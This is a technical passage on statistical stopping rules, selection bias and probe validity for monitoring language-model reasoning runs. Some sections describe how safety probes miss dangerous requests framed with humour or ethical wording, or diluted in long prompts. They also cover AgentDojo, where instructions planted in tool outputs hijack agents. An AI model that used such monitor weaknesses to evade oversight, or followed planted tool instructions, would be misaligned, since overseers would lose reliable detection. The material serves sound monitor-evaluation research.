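Suppose μ and σ are both 200. After 1,000 tokens, the expected count is 5 phrases and the denominator is about 2.24, so a run with 12 phrases has a Z of 3.13. Xie and colleagues checked every 250 tokens and used the Šidák correction, which sets the false-alarm rate for each of m checks to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), where α is the overall rate. With 32 checks and α = 5%, the rate per check is 0.16%, which gives a threshold of about 2.95. The run stops because its Z exceeds this threshold. The correction assumes independent checks, but successive values of Z_t share most of their phrases, so Xie and colleagues call the method a practical approximation.

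Their other rule avoids that assumption by calibrating on the maximum over each run. The observer collects n runs in which the condition is absent, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest of these maxima, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest. If a new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. Scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the calculation treats each run as a single unit. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% limit at least 99.

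The running example needs one adjustment because most runs eventually settle on an answer, and the probe's score should be high once they do. The observer can find the commitment boundary in each calibration run by forcing answers on forks, then take the highest score before it. A threshold set from these scores limits the share of runs that pause too early.

Both rules worked well on text. Across 12 models and four sets of mathematics problems, the renewal rule wrongly stopped 0.8 to 3.8% of answerable questions and caught 47 to 71% of unanswerable ones. The rule based on the maximum wrongly stopped 2.6 to 5.5% and caught 49 to 75%. Detection was weakest on a dataset where many responses ended before the first check at token 250.

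A probe did much worse when the questions changed. Xie and colleagues trained linear probes on attention outputs to detect unanswerable questions, and set the threshold using the maximum probe score from each run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of answerable questions on which each rule wrongly stopped two 14-billion-parameter models.

| Rule and model | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU (mathematics) |
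|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, DeepSeek | 3.0% | 4.4% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Linear probe, Qwen3 | 6.0% | 2.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| One-direction probe, DeepSeek | 5.0% | 6.1% | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| One-direction probe, Qwen3 | 11.0% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 12.8% |
| Phrase density, DeepSeek | 9.0% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Phrase density, Qwen3 | 4.0% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

GSM-MC contains GSM8K problems, while MiP and MMLU differ more from them and produce longer reasoning. Longer runs give a score more chances to peak, which may explain part of the increase. Length cannot explain all of it, because a second probe made far fewer false stops on the same questions. That probe used only the single direction that varied most closely with the label. Xie and colleagues suspect that the ordinary probe combined several unrelated signals that happened to work on the training problems. The MiP figures are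 rough because the dataset has only about 50 questions.

Signals based on outputs can fail in the same way. Dong and colleagues moved stopping rules that read trial answers from one benchmark to another, and in 18 of 44 cases the rules lost more correct answers than the 5% allowed. Most failures came from moving to a task with longer reasoning. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 cases. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains more generally that a calibration may no longer hold after conditions change. For an observer, such a change could be a new set of prompts, a different sampling temperature or a new number format.

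### Waiting for more evidence

Instead of raising the threshold, the observer can require the score to stay above it for several tokens. If false alarms occur independently on 0.1% of tokens, only about 0.2% of 2,000-token runs will contain two in a row. Most of this benefit disappears if false alarms cluster. At the same 0.1% rate, if each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing on the next token, about 39% of runs will contain two in a row.

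A repeated answer can also be misleading. Dong and colleagues describe an age problem on which Qwen3-32B gave trial answers of 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109 as it reasoned. The correct answer was 109, but a rule requiring two matching answers would have stopped the model at 99, after 128 tokens.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence and tolerates gaps. Suppose that the probe fires, meaning that its score is above some moderate level, on 1% of tokens before the model has settled and on 20% afterwards. A firing is then 20 times as likely in the settled state and counts as log 20, or about +3.0. A silence is 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81 times as likely and counts as about −0.21. The CUSUM adds these values and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative:

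S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t)

With a threshold of log 100, or about 4.6, two firings with up to six silences between them trigger the alarm, however long the probe was silent before, which makes the method fast. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a learned CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the start of a false passage, while a linear detector that scored each token separately took 31 with the same false-alarm rate. These delays cover only the passages that the detectors caught.

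Each reset also creates another chance for a false alarm. In the example, more than 70% of unsettled runs of 2,000 tokens would raise an alarm, even if the tokens were independent. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* therefore treats the false-alarm rate as something to measure. One way to do this is to calibrate on the maximum of S_t over whole runs.

### An e-process worked by hand

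Removing the reset produces a rule with a provable limit on false alarms. The rule is easier to follow with multiplication than with logarithms. The evidence M starts at 1, each firing multiplies it by 20, and each silence multiplies it by about 0.81. If the model has not settled, which is the null hypothesis, the average factor is

0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.808 = 1

so the evidence has no tendency to grow on average. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) gives the general definition. An e-process is a non-negative quantity whose expected value under the null is at most 1 at any stopping time, including one that the observer chooses while watching the run. A running product is an e-process if each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before it.

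Under the null, an e-process M has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α during a run (Ville's inequality). Suppose the observer stops each run when M reaches 100, or at the end if it never does. The average of M at stopping is at most 1. If more than 1% of runs reached 100, those runs alone would push the average above 1. Stopping at 100 therefore limits false alarms to 1% of runs, regardless of how long the runs are or how often the observer checks.

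In the example, two firings separated by three silences give evidence of 20 × 20 × 0.81³ ≈ 211 (using the unrounded factor), and the run pauses. With ten silences between them, the evidence is about 47 and the run continues. If the model is settled from the start, the evidence usually reaches 100 within a few dozen tokens.

The observer has to estimate the 1% firing rate from data, and the limit is sensitive to errors in that estimate. If the probe actually fires on 2% of unsettled tokens, the average factor is 1.19, and the best available limit on false alarms rises from 1% to about 4.5%.

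### Dependence and long quiet stretches

The simple version fails when false alarms cluster, even if their overall rate is right. Suppose the probe fires on 1% of unsettled tokens, but each firing has a 50% chance of being followed by another. After a firing, the next factor averages 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.81 ≈ 10.4 instead of 1. Around 5% of unsettled runs would reach 100, five times the 1% limit.

To fix this, the observer has to use the firing rate given what has just happened. Suppose a firing follows another firing 50% of the time before the model settles and 70% of the time afterwards. The second firing should then multiply the evidence by only 1.4, and a silence after a firing should multiply it by 0.6, so that the factors average 1 again. Real scores may depend on much longer histories, which a rule that looks back only one token will miss. *E-valuator* (2025), which tests whether an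 AI agent is heading for a wrong result, uses the distribution of the whole score sequence and does not assume that steps are independent.

Long quiet stretches cause the opposite problem, because the evidence shrinks while the model is unsettled. After 50 silences it is about 0.00002, and five firings in a row would raise it only to about 75. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens before it settles, the evidence will typically need more than 400 further tokens to reach 100, and the reasoning may end before then.

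One remedy is to restart the evidence at set times and divide the error budget δ among the segments. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) gives segment j a share of 6δ/(π²j²), so the shares add up to δ. If δ is 1%, stopping the run requires evidence of about 164 in the first segment, about 658 in the second and over 16,000 in the tenth. Restarts therefore help most when there are few of them. Another approach keeps the e-process but sets its threshold from reference runs instead of Ville's inequality. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) compares the two thresholds by how often each raises at least one false alarm over 700 tokens and how quickly each detects a real signal.

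### An e-process on real reasoning

Lee and colleagues built a stopping rule from two e-processes and tested it on three reasoning models and four sets of mathematics problems. The rule uses only the model's outputs. After each paragraph of reasoning, the software forces a trial answer. In the most successful version, the signal is the number of consecutive trial answers that agree, capped at eight and divided by eight. One e-process accumulates evidence for committing to the current answer when the signal is above its slow-moving average, and the other accumulates evidence for giving up on the question when the signal falls.

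Each step multiplies the accumulated evidence by 1 + λφ, where φ measures the change in the signal and λ is the size of the bet. The software sets λ between 0 and 0.5, using only earlier steps. When the earlier evidence points the wrong way, λ is zero and the accumulated evidence stops shrinking, which eases the problem of quiet stretches.

The rule used no calibration data but did better than Conformal Thinking, which sets its thresholds from 50 labelled runs. With at most half the tokens of full reasoning, the rule reached an average accuracy of 57.4%, against 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking. When the rules could only commit, not give up, the difference was smaller, at 56.7% against 54.5%. Full reasoning reached 72.6%.

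The signal has to suit the stopping rule. When Lee and colleagues used the model's confidence instead, the e-process often failed to reach its threshold, because confidence rose early and then stayed flat, close to its moving average. A fixed threshold works better for such a signal.

The formal limit on false alarms did not limit wrong answers to the same rate. With α set to 10%, the rule committed to a wrong answer in 26% of all runs where full reasoning would have found the right one, measured against the total number of runs. With α at 1%, it did so in 13%. Lee and colleagues state that their guarantee limits only how often the evidence crosses its threshold when the signal has no upward drift. Real runs do drift upward, since trial answers tend to repeat. The average final evidence for committing was between 158 and 1,118, depending on the model and dataset, but would be at most 1 under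 the null. The share of these errors at α = 10% also ranged from 16 to 41%, so α does not correspond to a fixed error rate. An observer who uses this rule should treat α as a sensitivity setting and measure the error rate separately.

### Do internal signals pause a run at better moments?

Dong and colleagues compared two stopping rules on Qwen3-8B, one based on activations and the other on trial answers. The first, HiddenStop, applies a linear classifier to the last token's activation in one layer at up to 14 checkpoints. The second, LearnStop, uses eight features from the trial answers and the text, including the model's confidence and how often the answer has repeated. They also included a static budget, which stops every run after the same number of tokens.

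All three had to meet the same error limit through a procedure called Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the calibration questions on which stopping early loses a correct answer, then uses a binomial test to check whether the true loss rate is below 5%. The procedure starts with the most cautious threshold and stops at the first one that fails the test. Passing at the usual 5% significance level takes at least 59 questions, because a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would still lose no correct answers on 59 questions about 4.9% of the time.

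At the same error limit, a rule that saves more tokens is better at detecting early that it is safe to stop. On the MATH-500 problems, HiddenStop saved 14.1% of tokens, LearnStop 25.2%, and the static budget, which stops at a fixed point, 13.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, HiddenStop saved 18.9%, LearnStop 26.0% and the static budget 31.1%. HiddenStop therefore saved about as much as the static budget on MATH-500 and less on MMLU-Pro.

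Better internal signals may still exist, because HiddenStop reads a single token with a linear classifier, the kind of probe that did far worse than attention probes in tests by Boppana and colleagues. HiddenStop also needs only one trial answer, at the point where it stops. When Dong and colleagues counted the reprocessing of earlier text at every trial answer, LearnStop saved nothing, while HiddenStop saved 9.5% on MATH-500 and 14.7% on MMLU-Pro. The static budget is a useful control for any inspection, because it shows whether pausing on a condition finds anything that pausing at a fixed token would miss.

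Pagadala's study of the looped model shows how much the choice of threshold can affect such comparisons. It compares Ouro's built-in exit gate, which reads the residual stream after each loop, with a trained probe that combines the gate's output with the current answer probabilities and their entropy. In some sense, every signal in the study comes from inside the computation, because the answer probabilities after the first three loops are not part of the model's normal output.

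Each method was allowed to lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy. When Pagadala chose thresholds whose measured loss on development data was within this limit, the gate saved more loops than the probe on the test questions, by 2.2% of the four-loop total. When the upper end of a 95% confidence bound also had to be within the limit, the probe saved more, by 5.3%. Under the looser criterion, five of the six combinations of method and benchmark lost more than 1 point on new data. Under the stricter one, the trained probe had no clear advantage over the KL divergence between loops, which needs no training, so it makes sense to try a simple measure of change before training a probe. On Social IQa, a benchmark outside the development data, the probe's stopping rule lost 3.3 points.

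Both groups tested most of their rules on stored runs, which lets an observer record the signals once and compare many stopping rules afterwards. To check this method, Pagadala ran three rules with real early stopping on 600 questions, and the stopping point and answer matched the stored result in all 1,800 cases. But when Dong and colleagues sampled new reasoning for the same questions, LearnStop stopped at the point predicted from the stored run in only 53 to 58% of cases, although the share of runs it stopped early was within 5 percentage points of the prediction. Stored runs can therefore show how often a rule is likely to fire, but not where it will fire in a fresh run.

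## What the stopped runs say about all runs

Even if pausing doesn't change a run, an observer who inspects only the paused runs studies a selected sample. How misleading that sample is depends on how common the probed property is, what errors the probe makes and how long the runs last.

### When most stops are false

The problem is worst when the property is rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could cause serious real-world harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, and the probes read the residual stream at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The six test sets included medical transcripts, mental health posts and conversations involving tools. GPT-4o labelled these too. The researchers removed ambiguous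 examples and balanced each set so that half the examples were high-stakes.

The probes' mean AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes example scores above a random low-stakes one, was over 0.91. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes examples, the best probe detected only about 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language model that the researchers prompted or fine-tuned for the same task detected about 55%.

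Suppose an observer uses this probe to pause runs, and 1 run in 1,000 is really high-stakes. Among 100,000 runs, 100 are real cases and the probe catches 43 of them. It also stops 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 runs. Only 43 of the 1,042 stops, or about 4%, are real. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula for this share, called precision:

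precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Here π is the base rate (the share of runs that have the property), TPR is the share of those runs that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of the other runs that it flags. The table applies the formula to the same probe at several base rates.

| Base rate | True stops per 100,000 runs | False stops per 100,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test sets | 21,500 | 500 | 98% |
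| 10% | 4,300 | 900 | 83% |
| 1% | 430 | 990 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 999 | 4% |

At the lowest base rate, catching more real cases hardly improves precision. With the language model's catch rate of 55%, precision rises only to about 5%. At a given base rate, precision depends on the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate, as *HALLMARK* (2026) notes in its tests of tools that check citations. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a probe that catches 43% of real cases would need a false-alarm rate of 0.043% for half its stops to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 7,000 negative runs without a false alarm.

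In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on data from the same study, with a threshold set on separate calibration examples. It caught 50% of high-stakes inputs and raised false alarms on 0.99% of the others, which would give a precision of 4.8% if 1 in 1,000 inputs were high-stakes. This is limited support for the 43%. Gao's analysis groups the inputs by medical specialty, so they are probably the medical transcripts, the only test set on which McKenzie and colleagues did not find low detection at this false-alarm rate. The 0.99% is also based on only 3 false alarms among 302 inputs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9%, and the precision from about 20% to under 2%.

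Real traffic would probably be harder, because it contains the ambiguous cases that the test sets leave out. The 1% also applies to one decision per conversation, not to repeated checks during a run.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter, with a false-alarm rate of 20 to 40%, and passing the flagged cases to a test that uses more compute. An observer can do the same. If a second test also caught 43% of real cases and falsely flagged 1% of the others, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would keep about 18 of the 43 true stops and 10 of the 999 false ones. Around two-thirds of the remaining stops would be real, but the observer would have missed 82 of the 100 real cases. The two tests' errors are also unlikely to be independent. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it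 once the researchers removed the word "emergency". A second probe trained on similar examples could easily make the same mistake.

### Which runs are over-represented

The 43 real cases that the probe catches are not a random sample of the 100. Humour and ethical-sounding language, as in a prompt about "responsible money laundering", sometimes lowered the probe's score on dangerous requests. A harassment request placed after a request for a Barcelona itinerary also scored lower. An observer who reads only the true stops will mostly see cases that state the danger plainly, and may conclude that the model has one typical way of handling dangerous requests.

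Gao found a more extreme concentration in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, every correct alarm came from tasks in the Slack messaging environment, one of the four tested. The pattern may be partly chance, because no monitor caught more than 2 of the 38 runs in which the agent carried out the instruction. Still, anyone studying those correct alarms would have learned only about Slack tasks.

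Length also affects which runs pause. Suppose half of all runs have 500 tokens and half have 5,000, and the probe raises a false alarm on 0.01% of tokens, independently. About 5% of the short runs and 39% of the long ones will stop by mistake, so long runs make up 89% of the false stops. In a reasoning model, long runs are often on hard problems, so the observer would see more hesitation and backtracking than the model usually shows.

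Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this effect at Google DeepMind with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They added whole code repositories to harmless coding queries, which brought the average prompt to over 900,000 tokens. One probe that scores a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.12% of the short queries and 82.14% of the padded ones. For another probe of this type, the rate rose from 1.88% to 43.97%.

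Averaging over the text has the opposite effect. An ordinary attention probe, which takes a weighted average, flagged 0.3% of the short queries and 0.0% of the padded ones, but missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, compared with 10% of short attacks. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It flagged 0.7% of short queries and 1.23% of padded ones, and missed 3% of long attacks. An observer can make the same comparison by plotting the share of runs that pause against run length.

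### A reading at the threshold overstates the signal

A threshold tends to select runs in which the probe's error happened to be high. Suppose a reading X is the sum of a signal S and noise N, which are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance 1. Half of the variance in the readings then comes from the signal, so

E[S | X = x] = x · Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(N)) = x/2

Runs with a reading of 3 have an average signal of 1.5, and only about 1.7% of them have a signal of 3 or more. If the observer pauses every run with a reading of at least 3, the average reading at the pause is about 3.5 and the average signal is about 1.75.

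This is regression to the mean. According to *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016), when any two measurements are expressed in units of their standard deviations, the predicted value of the second is the first multiplied by their correlation. In the example, two readings of the same run with independent noise would have a correlation of 0.5, so a second reading would also average 1.5.

The signal need not be normal for a correction to work. If the noise is normal with variance 1, Tweedie's formula gives the expected signal as

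E[S | X = x] = x + d/dx log p(x)

where p is the density of the readings over all runs. In the example, p is normal with variance 2, the second term is −x/2, and the answer is again 1.5. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use in genetics, where the variants that pass a significance threshold tend to have overestimated effects. Estimating p requires readings from runs that never triggered, so the software should log scores for every run and not only for those that pause.

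Most of the noise in a probe's score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested how batch size and number format affect probes on three models. Rerunning the probes on the same prompt under different settings changed fewer than 1 verdict in 1,000. This noise comes from how the probe responds to the particular text, as with the word "emergency".

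Selecting runs with low scores causes the same problem in reverse. Shanks criticises studies of unconscious perception that select participants who scored at or below chance on a test of awareness and find that they still perform above chance on the task. In his simulation of 200 participants, the two measures had a correlation of 0.28. Participants with awareness scores of zero or below still averaged 64 on the performance measure, compared with 101 for the whole group, because the awareness score was noisy. An observer could make the same mistake by selecting moments when the probe's score for "settled" is low, forcing an answer, and finding that it often matches the final one. This would not show that the model had settled in some way its activations do not reveal, because some of the low scores are just errors.

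### Estimates taken at the moment of stopping

A stopping rule can also bias an error-free measurement. Suppose each sentence of a model's reasoning has a 10% chance of expressing doubt, independently of the others. The observer pauses at the first such sentence and records the share of sentences so far that expressed doubt. If the run pauses at sentence N, this share is 1/N.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) derive the average for this kind of rule in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* If the true rate is μ, the recorded share averages μ·ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), which is 25.6% when μ is 10%. A run that pauses at its first sentence contributes a share of 100%, and no run can err as far in the other direction. More generally, the bias equals −Cov(mean, N)/E[N]. Runs with high averages stop sooner, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive.

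In runs that never trigger a pause, the share is too low instead of too high. If every run ends after ten sentences, 35% of runs contain no doubt and give a share of zero. The other 65% pause and give an average share of 36%. Neither share is close to 10%. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) finds the same split in sequential tests, where the average is too high in tests that cross the boundary and too low in tests that end before reaching it.

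In this example the observer can remove the bias by pooling all the runs and dividing the number of doubtful sentences by the total number of sentences. Shin and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the observations at the stopping time equals the true mean multiplied by the expected number of observations, so the pooled share approaches 10% as runs accumulate. The proof assumes that every sentence has the same chance of expressing doubt. If some runs are more doubtful than others, the pooled share gives more weight to the longer runs.

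### Sampling beyond the triggered runs

A closer control than a static budget is to pair each triggered pause with a pause at the same token position in another run, regardless of that run's score. The other run must still be going at that position and should answer the same question if possible. Pairing by position matters because models get closer to a settled answer as they write. If forced answers agree with the final answer in 90% of triggered pauses and 85% of comparison pauses, the condition accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the agreement. This control doubles the number of inspections.

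Matched pauses do not show how many real cases the condition missed, so the observer also has to inspect a random sample of silent runs, those that never triggered it. In the high-stakes example, 57 of the 98,958 silent runs are missed cases, and a random audit of 1,000 silent runs has a 56% chance of finding none of them. Finding none would rule out only a miss rate above about 0.3% of silent runs. That still allows for almost 300 missed cases and a probe detection rate as low as 13%. Audits of silent runs are much more informative when the property is common, as it is with settled answers.

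If every run has a known, non-zero chance of inspection, the observer can combine triggered and silent runs by weighting each inspected run by 1 divided by that chance. Suppose there are 100 real cases, of which the trigger catches 43 and misses 57, and the observer inspects every triggered run and a random 1% of the silent ones. Each real case found among the silent runs then counts as 100. The estimated total is right on average, but a single audit will usually give 43 or 143, and the standard deviation is about 75. Inspecting more of the silent runs with high scores may help. If 50 of the 57 missed cases were among the top 5% of silent scores, drawing half of the audited silent runs from that 5% would reduce the standard deviation to about 42. When the observer pauses runs by a random draw at each token, longer runs are more likely to be paused, and weighting corrects for this too.

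Measuring again after the stop corrects for regression to the mean. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes the same principle in genetics, where researchers select variants in one part of the sample and estimate their effects in the rest. For a paused run, the observer could force answers on several forks or use a second probe trained on different examples. Both add computation, and the second probe needs its own labelled data. The new measurement gives a less biased estimate for the paused runs but no information about the runs that were not stopped.

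None of these methods corrects for a condition that the observer chose because its stops looked interesting. If someone tries 20 conditions that have no real effect and keeps the one with the largest apparent effect, that effect will average about 1.9 standard errors above zero. The observer can avoid this bias by fixing the probe, layer, threshold and measure of success in advance and testing them once on new runs.

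Gao's tests illustrate the drawbacks of doing this. On AgentDojo, the main activation probe's threshold was meant to keep the false alarm rate within 10%, but the rate on the test tasks was 18.7%. A second benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, had only 23 independent negative calibration examples, and certifying a threshold for a 10% limit takes at least 29. The plan therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms.

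## Reading the paused state

A probe can use any clue that works to trigger a pause, but the same score is weaker evidence for a claim about the paused model, such as that it had settled on its answer. The clue may come from the wording of the text, the model may carry the information without using it, or the probe may have computed the answer itself.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe gives each number in an activation z a weight, adds the weighted numbers to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

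p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

To train the probe, the observer collects activations and labels each one 1 if a forced answer showed that the model had settled and 0 if not. A program then adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, while the model's weights stay frozen. A total of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a total of 2.2 means 90%.

The probability also depends on the base rate of settled states. If a score of 90% is accurate when half the sentences come from settled states, the same score corresponds to a probability of only about 50% when a tenth of them do.

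A good fit to the training examples proves very little. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, even labels assigned by coin flips. Only accuracy on new examples counts, and these should come from questions not used in training. Sentences from one run share a topic and vocabulary, so a probe tested on a question from its training set can score well by associating that topic and vocabulary with the labels.

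### Information that the model carries but does not use

Suppose a layer writes two numbers, and later layers read only the first. If the second number is 1 when the prompt is in French and 0 otherwise, a probe can use it to detect French perfectly, but changing it would not affect the output.

A 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can recover features that a trained network inherits from its word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, but does not use for its task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites this study in its critique of the field's statistics.

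Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for use by deleting the information. The observer trains a linear probe and removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights:

z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w

The observer then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the deletion until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model then continues from the stripped activation. If the output stays the same, the model probably did not need the information in that form at that layer, although later layers may have compensated, as they did when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers. If the output changes, the observer has to delete the same number of random directions for comparison, because any deletion can do damage.

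Méloux and colleagues cite later work by Canby and colleagues that documents fragilities and trade-offs in this family of methods. Deletion can also remove more than its target. If French prompts tend to be shorter, for example, deleting the direction for French removes some information about length. Each further round increases the risk of such losses, but stopping early leaves traces of French that the model could still use.

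### What the probe can work out for itself

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the observer wants to know whether the model has compared them. No linear probe can correctly classify all four combinations as "same" or "different" from a and b alone, so if one succeeds, the activation must contain something closer to the result. An MLP probe has a hidden layer and can make the comparison itself, so its success does not show that the model did. In the extreme case, a probe as capable as the model could recover the whole problem from the activations and solve it. A more expressive probe therefore makes a positive result weaker evidence about the model and a negative result stronger evidence.

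Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure part of this effect. In a typical probing task, the probe predicts the part of speech of each word. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps in all sentences, so "cat" might always belong to category 7. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them from the words' identities. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on real labels and 60% on random ones, and an MLP probe scores 92% and 88%. The MLP probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model.

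Selectivity measures how easily a probe memorises. It does not show whether the model uses the information. A probe with high selectivity might also still perform a simple computation itself, such as comparing a and b.

Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes to predict a model's final choice. Such a probe can combine clues from hundreds of positions that the model itself may never have combined. One check is to train the same kind of probe on the word embeddings, before the first layer has run. If it does equally well there, the probe can predict the choice from the text without using anything the model computed.

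### When the measurement changes the model

Some researchers test what a model has learned by fine-tuning it briefly on a new task and measuring how well it does. Unlike a probe on frozen activations, this changes the model's weights. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that such a test can destroy knowledge the model had or add knowledge it lacked.

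The networks in this study were trained to predict the next state of a physical system. One was a 109-million-parameter transformer trained on planetary orbits, and the researchers tried to read the gravitational force from it. Others predicted a simulated supernova, and from these they tried to read its internal energy. All tests used conditions outside the training range. The table gives the average percentage error and, for the orbits, the correlation with the true force.

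| Method | Orbits: error | Orbits: correlation | Supernova: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 65.2% | 0.45 | 142.1% |
| One linear probe, frozen model | 24.5% | 0.91 | 140.4% |
| A linear probe for each time step, frozen model | 12.1% | 0.96 | 93.2% |
| MLP probe, frozen model | 22.5% | 0.88 | 125.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 81.5% | 0.05 | 18.3% |

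In the orbit model, a single linear probe could read the force well until full fine-tuning removed nearly all of the correlation. Training only on stars of one mass changed the weights of the deeper layers by about 10%, and the activations there lost most of their resemblance to the originals. Speed and orbital radius became harder to read from the neurons that changed most, but mass did not.

The supernova models failed in the opposite direction. None had learned to predict the explosion well, and the frozen linear probe recovered almost no information. Full fine-tuning then reduced the error to 18.3%, with a spread of 18.5 points. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned result would have credited the original model with knowledge that came from the new labels.

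As an alternative, Internò and colleagues propose keeping the model frozen and reading it with the same linear map at every time step. They compare this with a probe on the raw input and search for a short formula that reproduces the probe's output. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the search gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5.

The paper also classes MLP probes as invasive, but its results do not support that. A probe on frozen activations cannot alter them, and the MLP and linear probes did about equally well on orbits and both failed on the supernova. Fine-tuning caused the damage. The concern about expressive probes is still valid, since the separate probes for each time step reached the lowest error on orbits partly because they could adapt to each step.

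### Readings from a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model. They replaced its weights with random numbers, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and trained a simple probe on the activations. The probe classified the reviews as positive or negative better than chance.

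Unlike the salmon's response, the probe's accuracy may reflect a real pattern. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so the activations still depend on whether a review contains the word "awful". But this accuracy doesn't show that the network has learned about sentiment.

Their remedy is to repeat the analysis on B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

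With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. If one copy matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 9.5%, above the usual 5% limit.

For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the 20 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. A third test probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the coordinates of places given their names. Here the random copies kept the trained word embeddings, so the comparison measured what the later layers added, and the final layers did better than the copies.

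The result for film reviews does not show that BERT ignores sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, and the test could detect a difference only if the trained network beat all 20 copies. A standard correction for testing 12 layers would require at least 239 copies. Comparing the trained network's best layer with each copy's best layer needs fewer copies and is still fair, because every network's score is the best of 12 layers.

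Méloux and colleagues call the random-network test a very low bar. They think the larger problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same recordings equally well. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against other plausible computations, and report a range of explanations the data allow.

### Words from a lens

A probe measures one property that the observer chose in advance. Other methods turn an activation into words, which can reveal something the observer had not thought to look for. The simplest is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers, multiplies the residual stream by the matrix that normally produces the logits, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works in late layers, but earlier layers represent information differently, so the list often makes no sense there.

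Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, correct for this difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They calculate how a small change to the residual stream z at layer l and position t would affect the stream after the last layer, at the same position and all later ones. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

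J_l = E[∂z_final(t′) / ∂z_l(t)], with t′ ≥ t

lens(z_l) = softmax(W · norm(J_l z_l))

Here W is the matrix that produces the logits, and norm is the usual rescaling applied before it. The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

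The lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the residual stream. The J-space consists of all positively weighted sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

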